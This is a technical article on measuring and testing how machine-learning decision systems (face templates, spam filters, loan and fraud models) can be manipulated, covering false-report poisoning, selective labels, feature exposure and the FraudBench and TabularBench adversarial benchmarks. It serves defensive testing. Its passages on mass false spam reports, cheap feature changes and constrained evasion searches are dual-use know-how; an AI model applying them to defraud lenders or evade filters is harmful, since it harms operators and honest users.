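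Comparing the template with the original enrolment after every update would also catch slow attacks. *Your signature is your password* (2020), about signatures drawn on phones, suggests asking the user for further proof of identity and enrolling her again when the template differs too much from the original. An owner whose appearance has changed will occasionally have to repeat the enrolment, but this seems a minor inconvenience. NIST allows templates to adapt but requires a limit on how long they may do so.

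To test a self-updating template before release, testers can enrol a volunteer and then have another person, ideally the volunteer's brother or sister, use the device repeatedly. The attempts should include some where the face nearly matches and the person then enters the correct passcode, since this is an intended way to change the template. After each update, testers measure how often the device accepts the second person's ordinary face and how often it rejects the owner. They then stop the second person's attempts and check that this person loses access when the operator's rules require it. Repeating the test with an owner who grows a beard or starts to wear glasses shows how many legitimate updates the defences would block.

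### Organised false reports

A template usually affects one person, but a model that learns from feedback can change for everybody. Gmail's spam protection uses machine learning "powered by user feedback", including reports that a message is or isn't spam, according to a Google statement quoted by the Daily Dot. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), by Google's head of anti-abuse research, describes how advanced groups of spammers exploited this feedback by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". There were at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't report how much these attempts changed the filter.

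False reports can also harm innocent people. Bursztein describes users of the forum 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking, and a black-market post about using Google against a competitor. He advises operators never to let reports trigger a penalty directly. They should first check whether the reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence. Operators should also not assume that whoever benefits from fake activity paid for it, because attackers sometimes buy fake likes for somebody else's photograph to get its owner punished or to hide their own fake activity.

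Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples each user can contribute, to limit the effect on training. Suppose 1,000 honest users report on a type of message, and 900 of them call it spam. If a spammer with 100 accounts then reports it as legitimate 20 times from each, the share of spam reports falls from 90% to 30%. If only one report per account counts, the share falls to 82%. The cap works less well against someone with 2,000 accounts, which is one reason accounts are worth buying and selling.

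Almeida's advice to retrain often is therefore safest when the labels come from something the attacker can't control, such as a missed loan payment or an investigator's finding.

### Refused cases never get a label

A loan model learns from whether people repaid, but the bank only finds this out about people it lent to. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It occurs even if no one is dishonest, because the model's decisions determine which repayment outcomes its developers see.

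Some operators fill the gap by treating every refusal as correct. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes this as common practice in fraud detection, where the operator never learns whether a blocked applicant was honest. About 1% of the applications in the paper's data were fraudulent, and banks usually allow a model to flag up to 5% of honest applicants. At that limit, a model screening 10,000 applications flags 495 honest ones. Even if it also catches all 100 fraudulent ones, 83% of the applications that the next model is trained to treat as fraud are honest.

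The researchers simulated four rounds of such retraining on more than 500,000 real account applications to a large bank. Measured against the contaminated labels, the model flagged 5% of honest applicants in every round, but the true rate among older applicants rose from 8% to 30%. Setting a separate threshold for each age group to equalise error rates did not solve the problem, because the operator would have calculated the thresholds from the same faulty labels. Dropping less recent training data brought the apparent error rate closer to the true one but seemed to widen the gap between age groups.

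Leaving refused cases out of the retraining data is not safe either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a simple example of a lender. One applicant in ten has x = 1, the others have x = −1, and all of them would repay. The lender scores each applicant as θx, where θ is a number between 0 and some maximum, and lends to anyone who scores at least 0. With complete information the best θ is 0, which gives everybody a loan. But if θ starts slightly above 0, the lender sees repayments only from applicants with x = 1. Retraining on those repayments pushes θ to its maximum, so the model becomes as confident as it can be while still refusing nine in ten applicants who would have repaid.

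This lender is artificial, since most models could also learn that everyone repays regardless of x. But the example shows that an error can reinforce itself even when no user reacts to the model, and that more data of the same kind won't correct it.

Credit companies often estimate what refused applicants would have done, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls "reject inference". The estimate is reliable only if refused applicants resemble accepted ones in some known way. When several people make the decisions, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proposes using the differences between these decision-makers, since one loan officer might have accepted an applicant whom another refused.

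Valdrighi and colleagues estimate a range for a refused applicant's probability of repaying, instead of a single figure. If accepted applicants of one kind repay 60% of the time, and the repayment rate changes by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference between applicants, a refused applicant one unit away would repay with a probability between 45% and 75%. The developers then choose the model that performs best in the worst case within that range. In a simulation of lending over 400 rounds, this method came closer than the alternatives to a model trained on every applicant's outcome. Its weakness is that a lender can't learn the 15-point limit from accepted applicants alone. The researchers suggest estimating it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

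### Measuring drift before release

To test a system that learns from feedback, developers can add a known share of false reports to a copy of the training data, retrain, and compare the new model with one trained on clean data. They might try shares of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, first from a handful of accounts and then from thousands. Both models should classify a fixed set of cases with trustworthy labels, such as the "golden dataset" that Bursztein recommends for approving each new version.

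Developers who use false reports to test a spam filter should aim them at one kind of message, because a spammer would target messages like his own, and random false reports partly cancel out. In an invented example, making 1% of reports false changes only 0.3% of all decisions but lets through an extra 12% of the targeted spam. Developers would miss this if they looked only at the total. They should also retrain once on clean data with a different random starting point to measure how many decisions change from retraining alone, which may be 0.2%.

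Developers can test how missing labels affect a model by hiding outcomes they already know. They take past cases with known outcomes, hide the outcome wherever the current model would have refused, retrain, and repeat this for several rounds. They then compare the error rate calculated from the visible outcomes with the rate calculated from all of them. But past outcomes exist only for people whom an earlier model or employee accepted, so the test can't show how the model performs on the kinds of people who were always refused. A lender can find out by approving a small random sample of them and accepting the losses. An identity service can't reasonably let in suspected impostors, but it can have trained staff investigate a random sample of refusals and use their findings as labels.

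## How can each feature's exposure to manipulation be measured?

Comparing a retrained model with a clean one shows developers how much false reports or missing labels have changed it, but not which features let users manipulate it. To find that out, developers have to examine the features themselves, and they can do most of this work before release with a spreadsheet and a copy of the model.

### The feature inventory

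The spreadsheet, or feature inventory, has one row per feature. A bank might fill it in like this for the loan application from the first section:

| Feature | Source | Who can change it | Change that helps | Cost to the user | Takes effect | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared monthly income | Applicant's entry | Applicant | Up | Seconds, plus the risk of getting caught | At once | Payslip or bank statement |
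| Face similarity | Camera and face model | Applicant, through what she shows the camera | Up | Nothing for better light, more for a good mask | At once | Visit to a branch |
| Applications from this phone in 24 hours | Bank's own log | Anyone who uses the phone | Down | A day's wait or another phone | Within a day, or at once | None |
| Missed payments | Credit bureau | Applicant, by paying on time or using a stolen identity | Down | Months of payments, or the price of the identity | Months, or at once | Proof that she is the person on file |

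The cost column is the hardest to fill in. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) points out that the defender needs only a lower bound on the cost of changing a feature. If a system withstands everyone who can change a feature for $20, it also withstands people who must pay $50. A low estimate is safer than a best guess, since people guessed such costs poorly in the Kenyan experiment.

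The estimate should reflect the easiest way to change the feature, which may not be the obvious one. For example, an attacker can buy an old account instead of waiting for a new one to age. Kireev and colleagues model an attacker who buys Twitter bot accounts on darknet markets, so the cost is the purchase price. They also let the cost of raising a feature differ from the cost of lowering it. Anyone can raise the number of applications from a phone in a few minutes, but lowering it takes a day or a second phone.

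An inventory also needs rules about which values are possible, alone and together, so that testers don't waste time on impossible records. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives examples for a lending model. A count of late payments must be a whole number from 0 to 12, a person without a savings account must have a savings balance of zero, and someone whose account history grows by three years must get three years older.

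They treat age as impossible to change because they study how refused applicants could honestly qualify. That is right for real age, but the customers of Almeida's health insurer could type any age they liked. An inventory for manipulation therefore has to record whether the system reads a fact or only somebody's claim about it. It should also list the inputs used to calculate each computed feature, such as the debt ratio.

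### Exposure as the lowest cost of a change that works

With costs and rules in place, developers can measure exposure as the lowest cost of a feasible change that alters the decision. For a user with features x, it is

E(x) = min c(x, x′), over all feasible x′ that the model decides differently

where c(x, x′) is again the manipulation cost. A low figure means high exposure. If no feasible change alters the decision, the cost counts as infinite.

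Suppose a model calculates an applicant's risk as

0.5a + 0.8b + 1.5c − 2

and refuses anyone who scores above 0. One applicant has a = 2, b = 1 and c = 1, so she scores 1.3 and the model refuses her. No feature can fall below 0. Lowering a costs her 1 per unit, lowering b costs her 4 per unit, and she can't change c.

Lowering a by one unit takes 0.5 off her score, so removing a full point costs 2 through a, compared with 5 through b. She therefore lowers a first, from 2 to 0, which costs 2 and leaves a score of 0.3. To bring the score to exactly 0, she lowers b by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, at a cost of 1.5. She then passes at a total cost of 3.5. If b were also fixed, her lowest possible score would be 0.3, and she could not pass.

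The feature with the largest weight, c, adds no exposure because she can't change it, but its value affects who is exposed. An applicant with c = 2 and the same a and b would score 2.8, and changing a and b could lower that score by only 1.8.

The figure of 3.5 belongs to a combination of features. To see how much each one contributes, a tester can fix one feature at a time and recalculate the cheapest route for many refused users. Here are five of them:

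| a, b, c | Score | Cheapest route | Cheapest route with a fixed | Cheapest route with b fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.3 | 3.5 | none | none |
| 3, 0, 1 | 1.0 | 2 | none | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4 | none |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | none |
| 2, 1, 2 | 2.8 | none | none | none |

If passing is worth 4 to each of them, three of the five can afford the changes needed to pass. Fixing a, for instance by checking it against an independent source, would reduce that number to one. Fixing b would do the same, even though b is much more expensive to change. The bank could choose whichever check is cheaper or less trouble for honest applicants.

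*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) compares spam filters by the minimum effort needed to evade them, averaged over all the inputs an attacker might start from. It calls this average the "hardness of evasion". The average can be high even if a small group can evade the classifier easily, and it has no finite value if anyone has no way to evade it. For decisions about people, the share of refused users who can pass with no more than a given effort is probably more useful.

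### Why importance scores don't measure exposure

Developers usually already have a ranking of features by importance, often from a method called SHAP. SHAP compares one person's score with the average score and divides the difference among the features. In a linear model with independent features, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value.

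Suppose the averages in the example are a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.2. The refused applicant's score of 1.3 is 1.7 above the average, and SHAP assigns 0.5 of this to a, nothing to b and 1.2 to c. It therefore ranks c first, which she can't change, and gives b no importance even though she can't get accepted without changing it.

American lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, and many choose these reasons with SHAP or a similar method. Cheon and colleagues tested how often changing just one of the features chosen this way could reverse the decision. For each refused applicant in a real dataset on home-equity credit, they listed the four features with the highest SHAP scores and checked every feasible change to each one, using a simple logistic regression model. For 77.3% of these applicants, changing any one of the four features alone could not reverse the decision.

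That is only partly due to SHAP. Of the refused applicants, 22.2% had no way to pass and 36.8% could pass only by changing two or more features, so even a perfect list of single features would have failed for 59.0%. Changing one feature would have been enough for the other 41.0%, but SHAP named a feature that worked for only 22.7% of applicants. Leaving out the features that nobody can change raised that share to only 29.7%.

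SHAP can also show the direction of a feature's effect. Almeida recommends a beeswarm plot, which draws a dot for every person and shows whether high values of a feature tend to raise or lower the score. In his example, a model predicts whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s, and being older raises the prediction. Developers can use the plot to see which way a user would want to change a feature, but not whether she could change it.

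A partial dependence plot shows which values of a feature matter most. To draw one for income, a developer sets everyone's income to $2,000, averages the model's scores, and repeats the calculation for $2,500, $3,000 and so on. Another such plot showed the steep rise at around 54 in Almeida's heart disease model. But because each point is an average, a feature that raises the score for half the applicants and lowers it for the other half can produce a flat line. The method also creates impossible records, such as a company director with an income of zero.

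Averages can hide odd behaviour that a user could exploit. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her if she had cut this to 66%, but not to 55%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only change in income that could lead to approval was a cut of at least 581.

They instead propose a responsiveness score, the share of feasible changes to one feature that reverse the decision. In their example, the model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always reverses the decision, so that feature scores 1, while age scores 0.

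Responsiveness, the share of feasible changes to a feature that reverse the decision, complements the minimum cost because users may not know which change works. If only one of a feature's thousand possible values reverses the decision, and that value is easy to reach, the feature is highly exposed to someone who knows the value but much less to someone who has to guess. For features with many possible values, a tester can estimate responsiveness by sampling. If none of 500 random feasible changes reverses the decision, the true share is very likely below 1%.

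### Random noise on one feature at a time

Noise tests need no cost estimates, which makes them a common first step. PiML's *Robustness*, part of the documentation for a Python toolbox, describes one. Applied to a single feature, it works like this:

1. The tester chooses a feature, such as declared income, and a noise level, such as 0.1.
2. The software adds a different random amount to each test applicant's income. If incomes have a standard deviation of $1,500, the random amounts have a standard deviation of $150.
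3. It runs the model on the altered records and measures accuracy against the original correct answers.
4. It repeats this ten times, and the tester then tries higher noise levels.

By default PiML adds noise to every feature at once, so the tester has to name the one she wants to study.

Adding plain noise can create invalid values, such as 1.2 missed payments. It also works badly for features with a few huge values, because these inflate the standard deviation. For such features, the toolbox can add noise to a value's rank instead, but a small change in rank can be a very large change for the user. In the documentation's example, ten values range from 1 to 50, and a value of 3 has rank 0.7. Noise of 0.12 moves the rank to 0.82, which rounds to 0.8, where the value is 40.

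For categorical features, the software picks a share of the records and draws a new category for each at random, in proportion to how common the categories are. The new category can be the same as the old one, so with three categories that make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the data, a noise level of 0.3 changes only about 20% of the records.

Overall accuracy can hide the effect of a change, as it did with the drawn-on moustaches, so a tester interested in manipulation should count how many correctly refused applicants the classifier accepts after the change. The tester could also focus on those near the threshold. PiML can similarly limit the test to the 30% of cases with the largest errors.

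Noise tests suit accidental changes, such as those caused by typing errors or a cheap camera. The documentation for ValidMind's *RobustnessDiagnosis*, a similar commercial test, warns that Gaussian noise may not represent every kind of real change and that the pass marks are "somewhat arbitrary".

The main weakness of a noise test for measuring deliberate changes is that users don't choose their changes at random. Suppose a model has 20 features, each with a weight of 0.1, and a refused user must lower her score by 1.5. If she can move every feature by one unit, she only needs to move 15 in the right direction. A noise test that randomly moves all 20 up or down by one unit succeeds only if at least 18 move in the right direction, which happens about once in 5,000 tries.

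Testing one feature at a time can miss manipulations that combine features. In the earlier example, lowering a to 0 leaves the applicant with a score of 0.3, and lowering b to 0 leaves her with 0.5. No valid noise on either feature alone would get her through, so both would look safe, yet she can pass by changing both at a total cost of 3.5.

### Removing a feature and retraining

Developers can measure how much a model's accuracy depends on an exposed feature by removing the feature, retraining, and comparing accuracy on the same test cases. They have to retrain because a model trained with a feature may behave erratically without it. If two features carry nearly the same information, developers should remove them together as well as separately, since the model can use either one in place of the other.

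Kireev and colleagues took every feature they assumed an attacker could change and set it to zero in both training and testing.

| Task | Features assumed changeable | Accuracy with them | Accuracy without them | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting Twitter bots | Account age, likes and retweets | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Detecting card fraud | Card type, email domain and device type | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
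| Predicting home-loan default | 28 of 33 features | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

The operator of the bot detector could drop the exposed features while losing almost no accuracy. If the home lender dropped its exposed features, its model would lose about 70% of its advantage over guessing. Both estimates come from test data without manipulation. If users began to exploit the fuller model, its accuracy would fall, while the reduced model would stay as accurate as long as the list of changeable features was complete.

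### Rules that relate two applications

Another kind of test compares the model's answers to two related inputs. A bank may not know whether a particular applicant will repay, but it can still insist that a higher salary must not lose someone the loan. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, built a tool called NOMOS for rules like this. A developer writes the rule in a short formal language, and NOMOS turns it into a test program that

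1. picks an applicant at random from the test data
2. makes a copy with a higher salary, and discards it if the new salary breaks a stated limit
3. runs the model on both
4. records a violation if the model approves the original and refuses the copy.

The researchers wrote 30 rules for models that handled tabular data, images, speech, hotel reviews and a simulated moon landing. They ran 5,000 tests per rule and found violations of 24 rules. On a German credit dataset, they tested a neural network and a decision tree against ten rules, and each model broke six. The network favoured applicants after their credit history got worse in about 78 of 5,000 tests. The tree approved applicants only when they asked for a larger loan in about 122 of 5,000 tests, while the network never did.

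A test that finds no violations may be weak evidence of robustness. Neither credit model broke the rules about instalment rates, but only because that feature hardly ever affected their decisions. Random sampling can also miss a rare violation.

Each test runs the model at least twice, so the cost adds up if a supplier charges for every request. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, IJCAI 2025) extends NOMOS to skip runs that can't affect the result. For instance, if the model refuses the original applicant, the salary rule can't fail, so the copy doesn't need to be tested. In their experiments, the new version found as many violations as NOMOS and was typically 33% faster.

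Rules of this kind expose perverse tricks, such as asking for a larger loan to get approval, but they don't by themselves protect against exaggeration. A model that approves anyone who types a high enough salary still satisfies the salary rule. To test for manipulation, developers need rules based on the inventory, such as "raising declared income by 20%, with nothing else to support it, must not turn a refusal into an approval". Many useful models will break this rule near the approval threshold, so the bank has to decide how many violations it can accept.

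### Reducing a feature's exposure

If an exposed feature is too valuable to drop, developers can replace it with something harder to change. Almeida suggests older data from a trusted source, such as the income a customer's employer reported last quarter, though this figure will be wrong for someone who has just changed jobs. During an attack, engineers can also temporarily replace the feature with a neutral value that has little effect on the average score.

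Coarsening groups values into bands. Suppose every $1,000 of declared income adds 0.06 to a loan score, and the bank switches to bands of $1,000. Someone who earns $3,400 now gains nothing from declaring $3,500, but someone who earns $3,950 gains the full 0.06 by declaring $4,000, up from 0.003. Small exaggerations therefore no longer help most people, but they help those just below a boundary much more than before. Almeida warns that users may work out where the boundaries are. The bank also can no longer distinguish an income of $3,050 from one of $3,950.

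Capping limits how far a feature can move the score. In the worked example, developers could treat every value of a below 1 as 1. The applicant could then lower her score by only 0.5 by changing a, and would have to reduce b to 0. The cost of her cheapest route would rise from 3.5 to 5. However, an honest applicant whose a really is 0 would score 0.5 higher than before, and the model might refuse her.

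Developers can also make the model rely less on a feature without removing it. Almeida recommends doing this for vulnerable features by adding random noise to them in the training data.

Monotonic constraints force the score to move in only one direction as a feature rises. If developers also constrain any features computed from the same input, this is guaranteed for every possible input, whereas NOMOS can check it only on samples. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) measured how much the constraints reduce predictive performance on five credit datasets, using three software libraries that build models from many small decision trees. Its main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid.

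The constraints lowered AUC by between roughly zero and 2.9%. AUC fell by an average of 0.1% on more than 225,000 Lending Club test loans, with three of eight features constrained, and by 2.4% on a much smaller set of Polish companies, with 41 of 64 constrained. The predicted probabilities for the Polish companies also got clearly worse, as the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, rose by 12.9%. A lender that sets interest rates from those probabilities would care more about this than about the change in AUC, which measures only how well the model ranks borrowers.

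The protection a constraint gives depends on which direction users can change the feature. If a higher income can only help, users gain nothing by understating their income but can still gain by overstating it. The protection is complete when users can only change a feature in a direction that can't help them. Zhang and colleagues studied malicious PDF files, where attackers can easily add components but can't easily remove them. If a detector treats every extra component as neutral or suspicious, these attackers gain nothing by adding more.

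### Can fewer features make evasion easier?

Dropping an exposed feature removes one way to manipulate the model, but retraining shifts weight to the remaining features. Suppose developers drop b from the worked example because it barely improves accuracy, and the retrained model calculates risk as 0.8a + 1.5c − 1.8. The same applicant still scores 1.3, but she can now pass by lowering a alone by 1.625, at a cost of about 1.6, so removing the expensive feature has cut the cost of evasion by more than half.

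Ke and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their spam-editing experiment, and Zhang and colleagues tested it directly. They started with 500 candidate words for a spam filter and chose smaller sets in two ways. The first, the usual method, picked the words that gave the best accuracy. The second also favored sets that forced a spammer to change more words. Without attacks, the two kinds of filter were about equally accurate. When simulated spammers changed up to 20 words per email, filters built with the second method caught significantly more spam at every set size reported. The pattern was less consistent for the PDF detectors, and few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker knew the detector exactly.

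In *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) dispute the claim that using fewer features weakens a model. They argue that comparing the total change an attacker must make is unfair when the models have different numbers of features. They found that attackers had to make larger changes, relative to the number of features, to fool linear models with fewer features. The altered inputs also differed more from genuine ones, which should make them easier to detect.

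Both findings can be true. If an attacker must change 10 of 100 features in one model and 4 of 20 in another, the second takes fewer changes but alters a larger share of the record. When exposure is measured by the money or effort an applicant must spend on each change, the total number of changes is the relevant figure. The share changed matters to an operator who also looks for unusual records.

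There seems to be no reliable shortcut for predicting how dropping, coarsening or capping a feature will affect a model's exposure to manipulation. Earlier researchers had proposed checking how evenly a linear model spreads its weights, on the theory that an attacker has to change more features when the weights are even. Zhang and colleagues compared this measure with the minimum number of changes an attacker actually needed for 200 linear classifiers and found almost no correlation. Developers who alter a feature in these ways therefore need to recalculate the easiest ways to manipulate the retrained model.

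## How can a test find the worst realistic change?

With three features, a tester can work out the easiest manipulation by hand. Real loan data can have more than a hundred columns, so testers use an adversarial search instead. Software repeatedly alters a real record and looks for a version that the model misclassifies. The hard part is making sure a real user could have produced the altered record.

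### What the search may change

The exposure calculation in the previous section looked for the cheapest change that works. Most adversarial searches instead set a limit on the change, called the budget, and look for the most damaging change within it. For a record x with correct answer y, the software looks for the altered record x′ that makes

L(f(x′), y)

as large as possible. Here f is the model and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's score moves away from the correct answer. With a common choice of loss, a model that gives a future defaulter a 90% risk of default has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives her a 20% risk has a loss of 1.61.

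A typical budget is

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

with each feature measured in standard deviations. For the incomes in the previous section's noise test, an ε of 0.1 allows a change of up to $150.

A realistic search must also follow the rules in the feature inventory. It must change only features the user can change, keep each value within its type and range, and preserve relations between features, such as a total debt that equals the sum of its parts.

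Many published attacks skip some of these rules. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies, of which 33 froze features that users can't change, 38 enforced types and ranges, and 28 dealt with relations between features. Only 13 did all three. Some of the other 40 may have used data too simple to need every rule, but the review couldn't establish this. Some studies relied on a generative model to learn the relations from real records. This is risky because such models can produce records that break the rules, up to 99% of them in one finding the review cites.

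An altered record can obey every rule and still not reveal an error by the model. A borrower who asks for $8,000 instead of $10,000 may be a safer borrower, so approving her may be correct. Only six of the 53 studies considered whether the alteration changed the correct answer. Kireev and colleagues argue that such a change doesn't matter as long as the attacker gets what he wants. Their argument is convincing for payments, because a payment with a stolen card is fraudulent whatever its amount, but it is less convincing for loans.

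### Why tree models need a different search

In a white-box test, the tester can see the model's parameters. For a neural network, the tester can use them to calculate the gradient, which is how fast the loss rises or falls as each feature changes. If the loss rises with declared income and falls with the size of the loan, the software raises the income a little, lowers the loan a little, and recalculates the gradient.

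In a black-box test, the tester sees only the model's answers. The tester can try random changes and keep those that make the score worse, as Square Attack does. HopSkipJump needs only the model's final decision. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered records and creates new ones from the best, which are those that fool the model, stay close to the original and break few rules. The tester can also train a substitute model, attack it and try the resulting records on the real one.

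Gradients don't work on tree models such as XGBoost, which are common in fraud detection. These models add up the outputs of many small decision trees, which are built from conditions such as whether income is at least $3,000. Raising an income from $3,100 to $3,150 then changes nothing, while raising it from $2,999 to $3,000 makes the score jump. Because the gradient is zero almost everywhere, the software can't use it to work out which way to change a feature. Banks therefore usually test their tree models with black-box methods, even when they know every detail of the model.

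A test for the worst realistic change can find changes that few people would discover alone, because the software may send thousands of queries, far more than most users could.

### FraudBench: one attack under four sets of rules

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much the rules affect the result. They used four public datasets:

- loans from the American site Lending Club, of which 20% went into default
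- online payments known as IEEE-CIS, with 3.5% fraud
- simulated card payments known as Sparkov, with 0.6% fraud
- anonymised real card payments, with 0.17% fraud.

For the main comparison, they trained a neural network on each dataset and ran a white-box attack in ten steps, with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations per feature. They kept the model, the records and the budget the same and changed only the rules:

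1. **Unconstrained.** The software may change any feature, even if the result is a card that is 90% Visa and 10% Mastercard.
2. **Filtered afterwards.** The tester takes the same altered records and discards the invalid ones.
3. **Repaired.** The software corrects the record after every step, so that the next step starts from the corrected version.
4. **Repaired and frozen.** The software also leaves alone whatever the user can't change, such as credit bureau records.

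The loan data shows how a repair works. A loan's monthly instalment follows from its other terms:

instalment = loan × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

where r is the monthly interest rate and t is the number of months. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. Suppose one step of the attack lowers the loan to $9,500 and raises the instalment to $340. No loan on those terms has that instalment, so a filter would discard the record. The repair instead replaces $340 with $315.54, the correct instalment for $9,500, and the attack continues from there. For a category such as card type, the repair sets the largest value to 1 and the others to 0.

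### Measuring the damage when fraud is rare

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects fraud. Suppose 10 of 1,000 payments are fraudulent, and a model flags 20 payments, including 8 of the fraudulent ones. It makes 14 errors, so it is 98.6% accurate, while a model that flags nothing is 99% accurate.

Precision and recall describe the first model better. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags, here 80%. A lower threshold for flagging increases recall but usually reduces precision. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of fraud in the data, here 0.01.

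Zeng and colleagues report PR-AUC and the number of valid successful changes, which are altered records that changed the model's decision without breaking any rule. The figures below are averages of three runs. Based on the paper's description of its data split, each run tested about 26,800 loans and 11,800 online payments.

| Rules | Loans: valid successful changes | Loans: PR-AUC | IEEE-CIS: valid successful changes | IEEE-CIS: PR-AUC |
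|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.308 | – | 0.433 |
| Unconstrained | 3.7 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Filtered afterwards | 3.7 | 0.306 | 0 | 0.433 |
| Repaired | 2,071.0 | 0.105 | 93.7 | 0.079 |
| Repaired and frozen | 2,832.3 | 0.105 | 4.3 | 0.412 |

On the loan data, an attack that followed the instalment formula and left the borrower's fixed features alone found 2,832.3 successful changes. Under the same budget, filtering the results of an attack that ignored these constraints left about four. A tester who saw only the filtered results might wrongly conclude that the model was almost impossible to fool, when they mostly show how rarely such an attack produces a valid record. The filtered PR-AUC for IEEE-CIS is just as misleading. It equals the score without any attack because no successful change survived the filter.

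PR-AUC alone can overstate the damage a realistic attack would do. On the Sparkov data, the unconstrained attack cut PR-AUC from 0.626 to 0.005, but none of its successful changes was valid. With repair and freezing, PR-AUC was 0.501 and the attack produced 13 valid successful changes.

### Why freezing features had opposite effects

Freezing features gives the attacker less freedom. As we might expect, it cut the successful changes on IEEE-CIS from 93.7 to 4.3, but it raised them on the loan data from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3.

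The share of valid records explains the difference. Without freezing, 73.2% of the changed loan decisions came from valid records, which means the attack changed about 2,830 decisions in total. With freezing, it changed about the same number, all from valid records. The attack evidently worked without the frozen features because the model relied heavily on things borrowers control, such as the size of the loan. Freezing the rest only stopped the software from breaking other rules, such as the one that a borrower can't have more open credit accounts than accounts in total.

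On IEEE-CIS, about 198 of the changed decisions (47.4%) were valid before freezing. Freezing the features that the payer couldn't change eliminated almost all of these. An operator can therefore compare the counts before and after freezing to learn whether users control the features the model relies on.

The counts include decisions that changed in either direction, so some of the 2,832.3 may be good borrowers who looked like defaulters after the attack. A bank worried about manipulation would need a separate count of refusals that turned into approvals.

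### Which model looks most robust?

The choice of rules can also change which model a buyer would pick. Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack to compare the neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of both models and a simple logistic regression. The table gives the PR-AUC of each.

| Model | IEEE-CIS, unconstrained | IEEE-CIS, filtered | Loans, unconstrained | Loans, filtered |
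|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 | 0.121 | 0.305 |
| XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 | 0.179 | 0.360 |
| Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 | 0.139 | 0.367 |

On IEEE-CIS, the neural network is best without constraints and worst after filtering, while the reverse is true of XGBoost. On the loan data, XGBoost is best without constraints, but the ensemble is slightly better after filtering. XGBoost is best on the other two datasets in both cases.

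Neither ranking meets a buyer's needs, because the unconstrained attack includes impossible records and the filtered scores are probably close to how the models perform without an attack. A comparison under repair and freezing would be useful, but Zeng and colleagues didn't run Square Attack that way, so FraudBench doesn't show how XGBoost would do against a realistic attacker.

### Defences in FraudBench

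Adversarial training was the most successful defence for the neural network. During training, the software attacks the current model, adds the altered records to the training data with their correct labels, and repeats this as the model changes. The table shows PR-AUC under attack with repair and freezing.

| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
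| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Clipping moves any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. It didn't help on any of these datasets, which is unsurprising because the attack moved each value by at most 0.1 standard deviations and so rarely produced an extreme one. Clipping could still limit the effect of an extreme value, such as a declared income of a million dollars.

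The ensemble did much worse than the undefended neural network on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. It did best on the anonymised card payments, where it scored 0.794 against 0.598 for the undefended network. But each of those test sets held only about ten fraudulent payments, and the results varied widely between runs.

### What FraudBench leaves out

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that three runs may be too few for data with so little fraud, and that they tried only some of the known attacks. They also say that their budget is a standard stress test, not a model of the effort an attacker would need. A tenth of a standard deviation may be $150 of declared income, which an attacker can change by typing a different number, or a small change in the age of an account, which takes weeks.

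The small budget also seems to rule out any change of category on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. For a Visa card, the Visa value can fall only from 1 to 0.9, and the Mastercard value can rise only from 0 to 0.1. The repair then picks the larger value and restores Visa. A real fraudster can use a different card, so the low counts on these two datasets may understate what he could do. A tester can avoid this by letting the software switch whole categories and assigning a cost to each switch.

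### Results from other benchmarks

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) attacked more than 200 neural networks trained on five datasets, including Lending Club loans, phishing websites and intensive-care records. The attack tries a fast gradient method first, then uses a slower genetic algorithm on any record where that fails. Both methods make only changes that the dataset's rules allow.

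Among networks with ordinary training, the results of an unconstrained attack were unrelated to those of a constrained one, so developers can't use the easier, unconstrained test to choose which models to put through the harder one. Performance without an attack was also a poor predictor of performance under attack. On the loan data, the correlation between the two was only 0.15, though it rose to 0.76 after adversarial training.

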